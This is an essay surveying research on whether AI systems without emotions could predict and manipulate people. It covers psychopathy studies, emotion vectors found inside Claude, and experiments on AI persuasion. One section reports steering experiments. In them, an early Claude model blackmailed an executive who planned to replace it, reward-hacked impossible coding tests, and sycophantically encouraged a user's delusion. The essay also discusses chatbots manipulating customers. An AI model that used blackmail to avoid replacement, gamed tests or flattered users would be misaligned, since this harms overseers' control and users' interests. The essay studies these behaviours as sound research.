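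There is some evidence that psychopathic people can influence others successfully. Stephen Porter and colleagues reported in 2009 that psychopathic offenders in a Canadian prison were about two and a half times as likely as other offenders to get conditional release, despite their worse criminal records. They may have persuaded the parole board, although a study of records can't show why the board released them. Psychopathic people also seem to be better than others at faking good results on personality questionnaires, but questionnaires don't test whether they could keep up the deception when questioned further.

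Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare (2010) studied about 200 people whom companies had picked for management training. Those with more psychopathic traits got better ratings for charisma and communication but worse ratings for performance. They seem to have been good at impressing people, which is a kind of influence, but bad at much of the rest of the job. The study doesn't show whether their lack of feeling helped them. They might have been charming because they weren't nervous, for example, and a machine could lack nervousness without having psychopathic traits.

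### Why it can pay to be visibly angry

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that feelings can help you influence other people if they can see what you feel. Suppose a thief wants your $200 briefcase and knows that taking him to court would cost you $300 in lost earnings. If you care only about money, you won't sue, so he can steal it safely. If he can see that you'd be furious enough to sue anyway, he'll probably leave the briefcase alone, and you'll avoid the cost of suing.

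In the ultimatum game, too, if the proposer can see that a low offer would make the responder angry, the responder will probably get closer to $5 than to $1.

Guilt can make promises believable in the same way. Suppose a stranger asks to borrow £100 and promises to pay you £140 next month. There is no contract, and you couldn't find him if he disappeared. You gain £40 if he is honest and lose £100 if he isn't, so lending makes sense only if you think the chance that he's honest is above about 71%. If you know he cares only about money and never feels guilty, you'll refuse. He loses the loan even if he intends to repay it, because you can see that he'll have no reason to when the time comes.

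Frank concludes that people with real feelings can end up better off than people who pursue only their own interests. This happens only if others can tell the two groups apart. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found some evidence that they can. After talking for half an hour, strangers did better than chance at predicting who would betray them in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What if it can fake the signs?

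A cheat who can look honest can get a loan without having to feel guilty. Suppose half of the strangers who ask you for money are honest, and 90% of the honest ones have a certain warm, slightly embarrassed manner. If 20% of the cheats can fake it, a stranger with that manner is honest about 82% of the time, and you should still lend. If half of the cheats can fake it, the figure falls to 64%, and you should stop lending to anyone. You break even when 36% of the cheats can fake it. Faking works only as long as most cheats can't do it, and when it becomes common, honest people can't get loans either.

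Frank thought that some signs of emotion would stay reliable because they depend on facial muscles that most people can't move at will. Machines don't have this limit. A chatbot can write an apology as easily as a refusal, and designers can make a computer-generated face show embarrassment whenever they want. A customer who knows this has no reason to take the chatbot's apology as a sign of guilt. By Frank's argument, she should trust the chatbot less than she would trust a clerk who blushed.

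People may not judge signs of feeling carefully, so a sign can influence them even if it doesn't prove anything. Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky (2008), in *Chameleons bake bigger pies and take bigger pieces*, report that negotiators can benefit from deliberately mimicking the other person's behaviour, which people often do without meaning to. If the same is true of kind words, a machine could benefit from using them without persuading anybody that it has feelings.

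A system without emotions can make its promises credible in other ways. The retailer could publish a refund policy that a court would enforce, or put the £400 in an account that it can't touch. A program that always sues thieves will deter them as well as anger does, if thieves can check what the program does and know that nobody will switch it off. Frank's argument shows that an agent needs some way to commit itself, and emotions are only one way. Emotions matter most in informal dealings between strangers, where contracts are too expensive and nobody can inspect anyone's program.

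### Nerantzi on psychopaths and AI

Nerantzi mainly examines whether psychopaths and AI systems can be responsible for crimes, but she also considers how similar the two are. She focuses on AI agents that choose whatever action best achieves a given goal. Like psychopaths, these agents can work out how to reach their goals, and neither guilt nor compassion restrains them. She calls both "amoral calculators" and compares them to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and selfish person of economics textbooks.

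She also thinks both can fake empathy, and suspects this is the deeper reason people fear them. One of her examples is a customer-service chatbot that detects someone's anger and answers sympathetically, though it can't share the anger. Another is Jack Abbott, a convicted criminal and diagnosed psychopath, who wrote that he knew many emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination".

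Psychopaths differ from AI agents in several ways. They can feel pleasure and pain, and Nerantzi points out that they also choose their own goals, while AI agents pursue goals that someone else has set. A psychopathic clerk might cheat the customer because he enjoys it or wants a bonus. The retailer's system offers her the voucher because the retailer instructed it to, and with different instructions the same system might send the £400 straight away. So a lack of moral emotions doesn't by itself make a system manipulative, but guilt won't stop the system if manipulation serves its goal.

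Nerantzi limits the comparison to what psychologists call subclinical psychopaths, who are cold and manipulative but not especially impulsive. Many diagnosed psychopaths are more impulsive than this. The checklist also includes impulsivity, poor control of behaviour and a lack of realistic long-term plans. In a talk about her research, Baskin-Sommers says that psychopaths might quit one job after another with no new one lined up, or move house on a whim. Yet on laboratory tests, they don't always show the problems with self-control that this behaviour would suggest.

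Human psychopaths are a poor guide to how a patient system would behave, because they are impulsive. If a con man loses his victims' trust because he can't resist taking their money on the first day, his failure doesn't show that people without sympathy are bad at influencing others. We also can't assume that a patient system would treat people as he does. Suppose the retailer would make £60 a year from the customer indefinitely, starting next year, but cheating her out of £360 today would drive her away for good. An impulsive agent that values each year's profit at half the previous year's would value her future custom at only £60, so it would cheat her. A patient agent that values each year's profit at 95% of the previous year's would value it at £1,140, so it would send the refund. The patient agent wouldn't care about her any more than the impulsive one does, and it would cheat her as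 soon as it could make more than £1,140 by doing so.

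## Do language models lack emotions in the relevant sense?

Nerantzi's customer-service chatbot detects anger and responds sympathetically without sharing it. Developers can record every number a language model computes between reading a complaint and answering it, and several groups have used such recordings to look for emotions. They have found internal states that represent emotions and affect what the models do, but they disagree about what to call these states.

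### Learning about anger by predicting text

Suppose a language model is learning to predict text and comes to a complaint that begins "This is the second time in a month". If the writer is furious, she may go on to threaten to call her bank, and if she is just tired, she may ask when someone can come. A model that works out which she is will better predict what she writes next, so Sofroniew and colleagues think it is natural for such a system to represent emotions, even though nobody tells it to. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes an early example. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model only to predict the next byte of text, roughly one character, and it developed a single unit that tracked whether the text was positive or negative.

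After this stage, companies train the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the character should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect how he plays the part.

### Finding 171 emotions in Claude

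As Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads, it turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for each emotion in those numbers as follows:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding".
2. For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The main character had to feel the emotion, but the story couldn't use the word or a direct synonym. That made 205,200 stories.
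3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations within each one, starting at about the fiftieth word, when the emotion should be clear.
4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions.
5. They removed patterns that also varied a lot in emotionally neutral conversations.

The researchers call what is left an emotion vector. If one of the numbers averages 5 in the stories about fear and 3 in all the stories, that number is 2 in the fear vector before the last step. They can measure how strongly a text activates the vector. They can also add the vector to the model's activations and see how the model's behaviour changes, which they call steering.

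The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and wanted help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active at a life-threatening dose of 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, especially just before Claude's reply. The user was equally cheerful in both messages, so the vector seems to have reflected the danger rather than the user's mood.

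### Does the vector change what Claude chooses?

To test whether the vectors affect Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between them in pairs. They turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

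The researchers then steered Claude with 35 of the vectors while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the scores work like chess ratings, an activity that used to win half of its contests against a rival would win about 77% after steering with "blissful" and 15% after steering with "hostile". The vectors that had correlated most strongly with Claude's preferences also changed them most.

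Claude only had to name its choices in this experiment, but in two others it had to act. In the first, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company and discovered that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. (The researchers used an early version of the model because the released version recognises the test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.) In the second, Claude had to write a program that added up lists of numbers impossibly fast. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so it could pass with a shortcut that would give wrong answers for other lists. AI researchers call passing a test this way reward hacking.

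| Change to Claude's activations | Blackmailed the executive | Used the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

These changes were only about 5% of the typical size of the activations. Results on seven impossible programming tasks were similar. Cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers went from strongly suppressing "desperate" to strongly increasing it.

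Strong emotion could also spoil Claude's attempt at control. A little extra "angry" led to more blackmail, but a lot led Claude to tell the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage. Less desperation stopped the blackmail, but turning down "nervous" made it more common, and Claude expressed fewer moral reservations. So the experiment doesn't support any simple claim that an AI is safer, or more dangerous, with less emotion.

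Claude's reasoning didn't always show the emotion. With less "calm", it wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before cheating, but with more "desperate", it sometimes cheated just as readily while its reasoning stayed methodical.

The researchers also looked at sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested testing this by painting something specific and sealing it with a date. When the researchers increased "loving", Claude told the user that they might have extraordinary intuition and shouldn't fear their gift. Increasing "happy" or "calm" also made Claude more sycophantic, and reducing any of the three made it harsher. A person who cared what happened to this user would probably not have encouraged the delusion, so an internal counterpart of affection can produce warmth without sympathy.

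### Whose anger is it?

When the woman with the washing machine types in capitals, a model might represent her anger, its own character's reaction, or both. To separate these, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They found that Claude has one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the emotion of the other person. The first set would represent the customer's anger during her message and the assistant's patience during the reply.

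Neither set is specific to the assistant. The results were much the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The second set also seems to include some information about how the speaker might react to the other person.

This looks like simulation theory in reverse. Goldman's Lisa uses her own disgust to recognise John's. Claude seems to have learned what disgust does from other people's writing, and to use the same representation when its own character has to react.

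The vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the words Claude is about to write, not a lasting mood like that of a person who has had terrible news and stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. When Claude tells a story, the vectors track the character's emotions, and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues that included speakers who hid their emotions or talked about something else. It worked on similar dialogues, but the passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so the researchers didn't trust it.

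Researchers may have missed a lasting emotional state in Claude if it takes a form they didn't look for. Claude may also not need one, because it can look back over the conversation every time it writes a word. Similarly, a person with no memory could seem consistently annoyed if they reread the same annoying letter before every sentence they spoke.

Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether Claude feels anything, and they note that many other processes probably contribute to blackmail and cheating. Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors capture what Claude associates with each emotion, which may differ from how people behave when they feel it.

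### The same search in other models

Hollowell repeated the first part of the study on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. As in Claude, the vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotions were. This matched human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. So a model can develop this structure without being trained as an assistant.

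But Hollowell also found much of the structure in the numbers that Gemma assigns to each word before it processes any context. The structure may therefore reflect little more than which words are related. The steering experiments are much better evidence that the vectors affect the model's behavior, but Hollowell didn't repeat them.

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, got similar results for pleasantness in two smaller models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. How well the vectors separated intense emotions from mild ones depended heavily on which model had written the stories. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced the expression of six basic emotions to particular neurons and other components, and controlled the emotional tone of a model's writing by adjusting them.

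In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of whether models need these representations to understand people. They had two small Qwen models judge whether tweets were positive or negative, and removed some of the activity along eight emotion directions. This lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more in one model, and 1.10 in the other, than removing a similar amount along random directions. With sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The emotion directions seem to help a little, perhaps only because they overlap with a general representation of good and bad. Judging whether a tweet is positive or negative is also much easier than predicting what its author will do.

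### Recognising anger without catching it

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) apply the distinction between cognitive and affective empathy to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They tested whether its activations contained information about which of ten emotions matched a described situation. A simple classifier using the activations was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for one using only the words and 10% for guessing. While writing replies, the model also gave each emotion-related word in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention as other words.

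In 77% of 200 cases, the reply was less closely aligned with the user's emotion than the user's message was. The drop was largest for angry and furious users. Replies to grateful users were more closely aligned than the messages.

Bollepally and colleagues define affective empathy as giving a suitable response, so for them a calm reply to an angry person may be a success. If the term instead means coming to share the other person's state, the same result suggests that the model has little affective empathy. Claude's "loving" vector similarly became more active as it prepared to reply, whatever the user's mood. A good clerk might treat the woman with the washing machine the same way, since getting angry himself wouldn't help her. But nobody rated the quality of Llama's replies, and the researchers had told it to act as a medical assistant, which may have made it calmer.

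Another experiment comes closer to comparing one system with and without an emotion. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models impossible puzzles and kept telling them their answers were wrong. By the eighth turn, more than 70% of conversations with Google's Gemma 27B contained strong expressions of frustration or despair, compared with less than 1% for models from other companies. Gemma and two rival models had been about equally prone to this before their assistant training, which made Gemma more prone to it and the other two less prone.

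Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses. Highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across their tests, and negative emotions also weakened in its activations. Its scores on an emotion benchmark didn't get worse. Gemma could apparently lose most of its own distress and still understand other people's, which is evidence against the view that the two must go together. But the training probably changed when Gemma's character becomes distressed and left its general knowledge of distress in place. A model that had never learned about distress might do much worse.

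Models also describe emotions differently from people. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), 72 Americans and eight models were asked to imagine everyday situations that involved a named emotion and rate them on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was. The models' ratings were more alike for different cases of the same emotion, and further apart for different emotions, than people's were. Asking the models to answer as people from various backgrounds didn't fix this. Such a model might predict the typical angry customer well but underestimate how much angry customers differ.

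### Playing a character, or a working counterpart?

On one reading, Claude has learned about human emotions and uses what it knows to play a character. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross defend a version of this view in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026). They think an emotion has to involve interpreting a situation and then reorganising how the mind works, as fear does when it narrows attention and speeds up decisions, but they don't require a body or conscious feeling. They accept that Claude does some of this interpreting, but think its emotion vectors only change what it writes, as any other information in the text would. They add that the same emotion produces varied patterns in human brains, so a consistent fear vector looks to them more like the concept of fear than like fear itself.

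The second objection is weaker. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so it would look consistent even if fear took a different form in every story. The first objection is harder to answer. Goldenberg and Gross say that every pass through the network has the same structure, so nothing in it can speed up or narrow. But a model that reasons in writing can take more or fewer passes before it acts, and Claude's reasoning became frantic when the researchers turned down the "calm" vector. This might be the kind of reorganisation Goldenberg and Gross are asking for, though nobody has measured it in the way they propose.

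Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that for an emotion to belong to a system instead of just occurring in it, the system would need something at stake for itself, as an animal has in regulating its body. It would also need a history in which emotional episodes add up, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Claude's emotion vectors apply to whoever is speaking and don't maintain a lasting mood, so they fit her description of emotion without an owner rather well.

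On the other reading, Claude has something that functions like emotion. Nicole Rust argues in The Transmitter that Claude's states usually help it solve problems and sometimes lead it into irrational behaviour, much as our emotions do. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the emotion vectors are part of the machinery for portraying characters, but say they still matter. The model sends emails in character, so an executive who receives a blackmail threat has little reason to care whether the desperation behind it belongs to the model or the character.

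Claude has functional emotions if that means only states that serve some of an emotion's functions, but it hasn't yet been shown to have them by Goldenberg and Gross's stricter standard.

Claude is a poor example of a mind without emotions. Something in it becomes active in situations that would make a person angry, and this probably helps it predict what the person will write. So even if Claude predicts people well, that doesn't show that a system with nothing like anger could do the same. It also doesn't show that a predictor has to feel anger, because nobody has found that Claude feels it.

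If a model's kindness is only part of a role, another role could bring out different behaviour, and the same knowledge of emotions would help it play a con man. If its emotions instead work more like ours, they might affect its choices in many roles, and developers would have reason to watch for desperation as they watch for other faults. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could keep its model of human emotions separate from its own thinking. That may be possible, but Claude uses the same vectors for both.

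### Systems that learn by trial and error

All these models learned first from human writing. A future system trained mainly by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for getting results) might have no human character to play, and so no reason to use human emotions in its own decisions. Byrnes's worry about ruthless AI depends on this contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning.

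Such a system would probably still need a way to tell whether its plans were working. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a signal like this in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In the conversations they used, an assistant had to guess a hidden rule, such as including a dash, from scores of +1 and −1. They compared the model's activations before and after each successful guess and found a direction that seems to represent whether things are going well. When they steered the model along this direction as it solved maths problems, it stuck with its approach or stopped to reconsider, depending on which way they steered.

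Further training could change the signal. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word. Using that word in a program then made the copies explain their code less, as if they had become more confident in it.

Jiang and colleagues don't describe this signal as an emotion, but it serves part of the function that Oatley and Johnson-Laird attribute to emotions, which is to inform us how our plans are going. Qwen, like Claude, learned from human text, but a similar signal could exist in a system that had no concept of an insult. Such a system might detect that its plan to get the customer to accept the voucher was failing, and still have to learn from data about people why she had started typing in capitals.

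## How well do AI systems predict and persuade people?

Researchers can measure how well a language model predicts people without settling whether it has anything like anger. The easiest way is to give it a written test of emotional understanding. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor has left Alfonso's workplace, and the expected answer is that Alfonso most likely feels relief, rather than joy, hope, regret or sadness.

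Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores came from the studies that had originally validated the tests, with between 112 and 200 people each:

| What the test asks | Models | People | Cohen's *d* |
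|---|---|---|---|
| What someone in a given situation most likely feels | 78% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Which two emotions a longer story describes | 85% | 67% | 1.1 |
| What someone in a bad situation should do | 78% | 52% | 4.1 |
| How to think about a setback of your own at work | 86% | 56% | 3.1 |
| How to deal with a colleague's or client's emotions | 75% | 45% | 1.9 |

Across the tests, the models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. Cohen's *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and psychologists usually call a value above 0.8 large.

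The questions for three of the tests are online, so the models may have been trained on them. That is less likely for the test about setbacks at work, whose questions are copyrighted, and the models still beat people by 30 points on it. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. The 467 people who took both versions got 62% of the original questions right and 63% of the new ones.

But the correct answers come from experts and psychological theories, not from people who were in these situations, so a high score shows that a model knows what people typically feel, or what psychologists think they feel. SM, the patient with very little fear, also had much of this knowledge but still had trouble recognizing fear in faces.

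### From tests to real feelings

Models do much worse at working out what a particular person felt. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) took 300 first-person reports of emotional experiences, hid any words that gave the emotion away, and asked four models, including GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek-V3, to name it. The models were right only 12% to 18% of the time.

Part of the drop comes from the format, which let the models answer with any word, so "furious" would presumably count as wrong if the writer had said "angry". But Malik and colleagues still judged the models' understanding weak on a second measure, which compared how much anger, fear and other emotions each word implies. The models also adjusted their answers to what the researchers told them about the writer. For example, they tended to predict weaker emotions from the same report when told the writer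 came from a Confucian culture.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English and Chinese. The models were worst at recognising hidden emotions. None got more than 38% of these questions right in English, although GPT-5 and Gemini scored about 57% in Chinese. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the colleague felt hurt, but the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. A system that makes the same mistake with the woman whose washing machine has failed might console her when she is about to ring her bank. Lv and colleagues report no human scores, so people may find these questions hard too.

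They also had the models hold emotional conversations and ranked them by comparing their replies in pairs. GPT-5 had the second-best average on the test questions in both languages, but it ranked eighth in English conversation and last in Chinese. In one conversation, the user had cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a present, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then listed ways to communicate. Doubao, a Chinese model with a lower test score, singled out the comparison with the colleague's wife as what must have hurt. Both models probably recognized that she was upset, but GPT-5 made little use of this in its reply.

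### Centaur and ten million choices

Predicting what people do is harder than naming what they feel. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected more than ten million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They described each experiment in words and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, naming the resulting model Centaur.

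They then tested Centaur on people whose choices it hadn't seen, and compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. From the published scores, one can calculate the average probability that each model gave to the option the person actually chose:

| What the models predicted | Centaur | Original Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
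| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A new game with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |

(These are geometric averages, which punish a model heavily for being confident and wrong.)

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It did worse on logic questions from a law school admission test, which Binz and colleagues had left out of its training. It gave people's answers an average probability of 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. If the questions had the usual five options, assigning 20% to each option would have done slightly better.

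Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspect that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in people's answers. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and replaced the instructions with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur mostly did not follow it. Its predictions got worse, but they were still better than those of the psychologists' models on all four tasks. On two tasks, its predictions were better even when Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of choices. People often repeat their last choice or alternate between two options, and a model can use these habits to predict choices without understanding the task.

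Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study. He thinks four tasks are too few to refute the whole approach, but enough to shift the burden of proof.

Another group of critics, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), let Centaur play the games by itself in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In one game, one of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until they swap after 50 rounds. People notice the change and switch. Centaur was good at predicting each choice from the ones before it, but in some of its own games it never switched. In another game, people typically explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. This conflicts with Binz and colleagues' earlier report that Centaur explored much as people do in that game.

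A system can predict people accurately on average and still miss the actions that matter most to someone trying to control them. Suppose a customer answers nine messages in a row from a retailer, then calls her bank instead of answering the tenth. A system that always predicts another answer is right 90% of the time, but it misses the only event that costs the retailer money.

Other critics object that Centaur doesn't work like a mind. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that it can recall far more digits than a person can and respond faster than any human. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Not working like a mind is a serious fault in a theory of human thinking, but it doesn't count against the modelling view.

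Centaur doesn't confirm the modelling view, however. Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing before Binz and his colleagues trained it further, and most of their experiments involve learning, memory or simple gambles rather than strong feelings. Comparing Centaur with Llama shows the effect of adding data on human choices, but doesn't measure the effect of emotions. No study has compared a system that has emotions with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. The experiment that made Google's Gemma calmer came fairly close, but it didn't test how well Gemma predicted what real people would do.

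### Forecasting the results of experiments

Models are fairly good at predicting how groups of people will respond on average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, which was as good as or better than human forecasters. The version published in Nature in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues ran an earlier test, *Can large language models help predict results*, in which GPT-4 did as well as 119 experts at forecasting the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions, though GPT-3.5 did not.

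Newer models can also forecast the results of experiments that aren't surveys. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave six models the plans of economics studies and asked how large the effects would be. The results appeared after each model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the six, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a rule that predicts the average effect in the other papers. On a test scaled like IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, these errors would be about 0.8 and 1.2 points.

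Most of the effects were small, so predicting "no effect" every time would usually have been close. Astra's average squared error was still 47% lower than that of this baseline. Vivalt also found that the models' uncertainty estimates were fairly informative, since effects to which they gave wider ranges were harder to predict. The study had no human forecasters for comparison.

The results are much worse in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which used models to stand in for participants in two field trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. The models got vaccination rates wrong by up to 75 percentage points. Their estimates of how much the campaigns helped varied erratically and sometimes had the wrong sign. Training the models on a pilot sample corrected the predicted vaccination rates but not the estimated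 effects of the campaigns, which were not clearly more accurate than forecasts made without a model.

One possible reason is that Vivalt asked the models to predict the result directly, while the vaccination study had them play the participants, a little like the difference between direct modelling and simulation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also played the participants when it predicted the survey experiments so well. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, also had models play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments, with some success. The simulated participants changed their minds in the same direction as the real ones, though not always by the same amount.

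Whether the models have to predict attitudes or behaviour may matter more. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that simulated answers can look very realistic and still give a wrong estimate of an intervention's effect. The mismatch was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, apparently because models predict that people who approve of something will do it. Survey experiments mostly record what people say, while the vaccination trials recorded what they did. A system with this weakness might predict that a customer who says a replacement "would be fine" won't call her bank.

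### Predicting one person

A forecast for a group can be accurate even if the model has no information about the individuals in it. Suppose 70% of the retailer's customers accept a replacement machine. A system that predicts "accept" for everyone will be right 70% of the time, but it can't identify which customers will refuse.

Researchers have tried to predict people better with digital twins, models meant to answer questions as one particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises an attempt that used interviews with the people being modelled. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the share of answers that person repeated two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and their twin gets 66% right, the twin scores 0.83.

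That was the average score on a large social survey for twins built from interviews. Twins built from only basic facts about each person, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, so the interviews added some accuracy, but most of it didn't depend on them. On economic games, which measure how people behave when there is money to share or risk, the interview twins scored only 0.66.

The problem is clearer in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which checked, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. Detailed information about each person improved the match, but the correlation was still only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. A system that predicts "accept" for every customer would show no correlation on this measure, however often it was right.

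*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar weakness when models used people's writing to predict their scores on personality questionnaires. Many of the models' predictions stayed close to the average score, so they were least accurate for people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 did best, but only on some traits. It dates from 2023, so current models may do better.

Models can also overestimate how rational people are. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) compared people's real choices between gambles with predictions from several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models overestimated how often people choose the option with the highest average payoff. Many people would take a certain £400 over a 90% chance of £460, but a model that considers only averages would predict that they gamble, because the gamble is worth £414 on average. A proposer who offers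 $1 in the ultimatum game makes the same mistake, and a model can apparently make it despite being trained on countless descriptions of people being cautious or proud.

This matters little to the retailer. With a million customers, it can make money from an apology that works slightly more often than another, even if it can't predict which customers will respond to it. It needs accurate predictions about individuals only when a single person matters a lot, as in a negotiation or a fraud.

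### How far can a chatbot change people's minds?

The philosopher Lydia Farina thinks better prediction will make manipulation easier. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, she points out that a manipulator benefits from recognising someone's emotions before trying to change them, and again afterwards to see whether it worked. This is plausible, but in the largest experiment on persuasion by AI, information about the listener made little difference.

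Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants discussed a political issue for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group who had no such conversation.

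In the last of the three studies, the leading models of early 2025 moved people by between 8.6 points (an older version of GPT-4o) and 11.8 points (a newer version of it). Someone who would otherwise have ended up at 40 would on average end up at about 50. The researchers also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a written message | 3.6 |
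| The newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the replies that another model predicted would persuade best | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The third row comes from a direct test of whether prediction helps with influence. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points for two freely available Llama models but only 0.6 points for the big companies' models, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter. The method is direct modelling, because the predictor needed only a record of which replies had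 worked on other people.

The small effect of personal information is harder to interpret. The models usually had people's opinions and reasons, and sometimes their age, sex and politics, but they didn't have years of someone's private messages, which might help far more. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) got a different result when 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters when it had a few facts about its opponent, and about as persuasive when it didn't.

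### Facts or feelings?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive chatbots worked mainly by making a lot of claims. The researchers tested eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which involves asking people about their experiences and listening without judging them.

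When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers varied the instructions, not the claims themselves, so the claims may have worked partly by making the chatbot look like an expert. We also don't know how readers felt about the claims, and a fact about hospital waiting times, for example, can frighten people as well as inform them.

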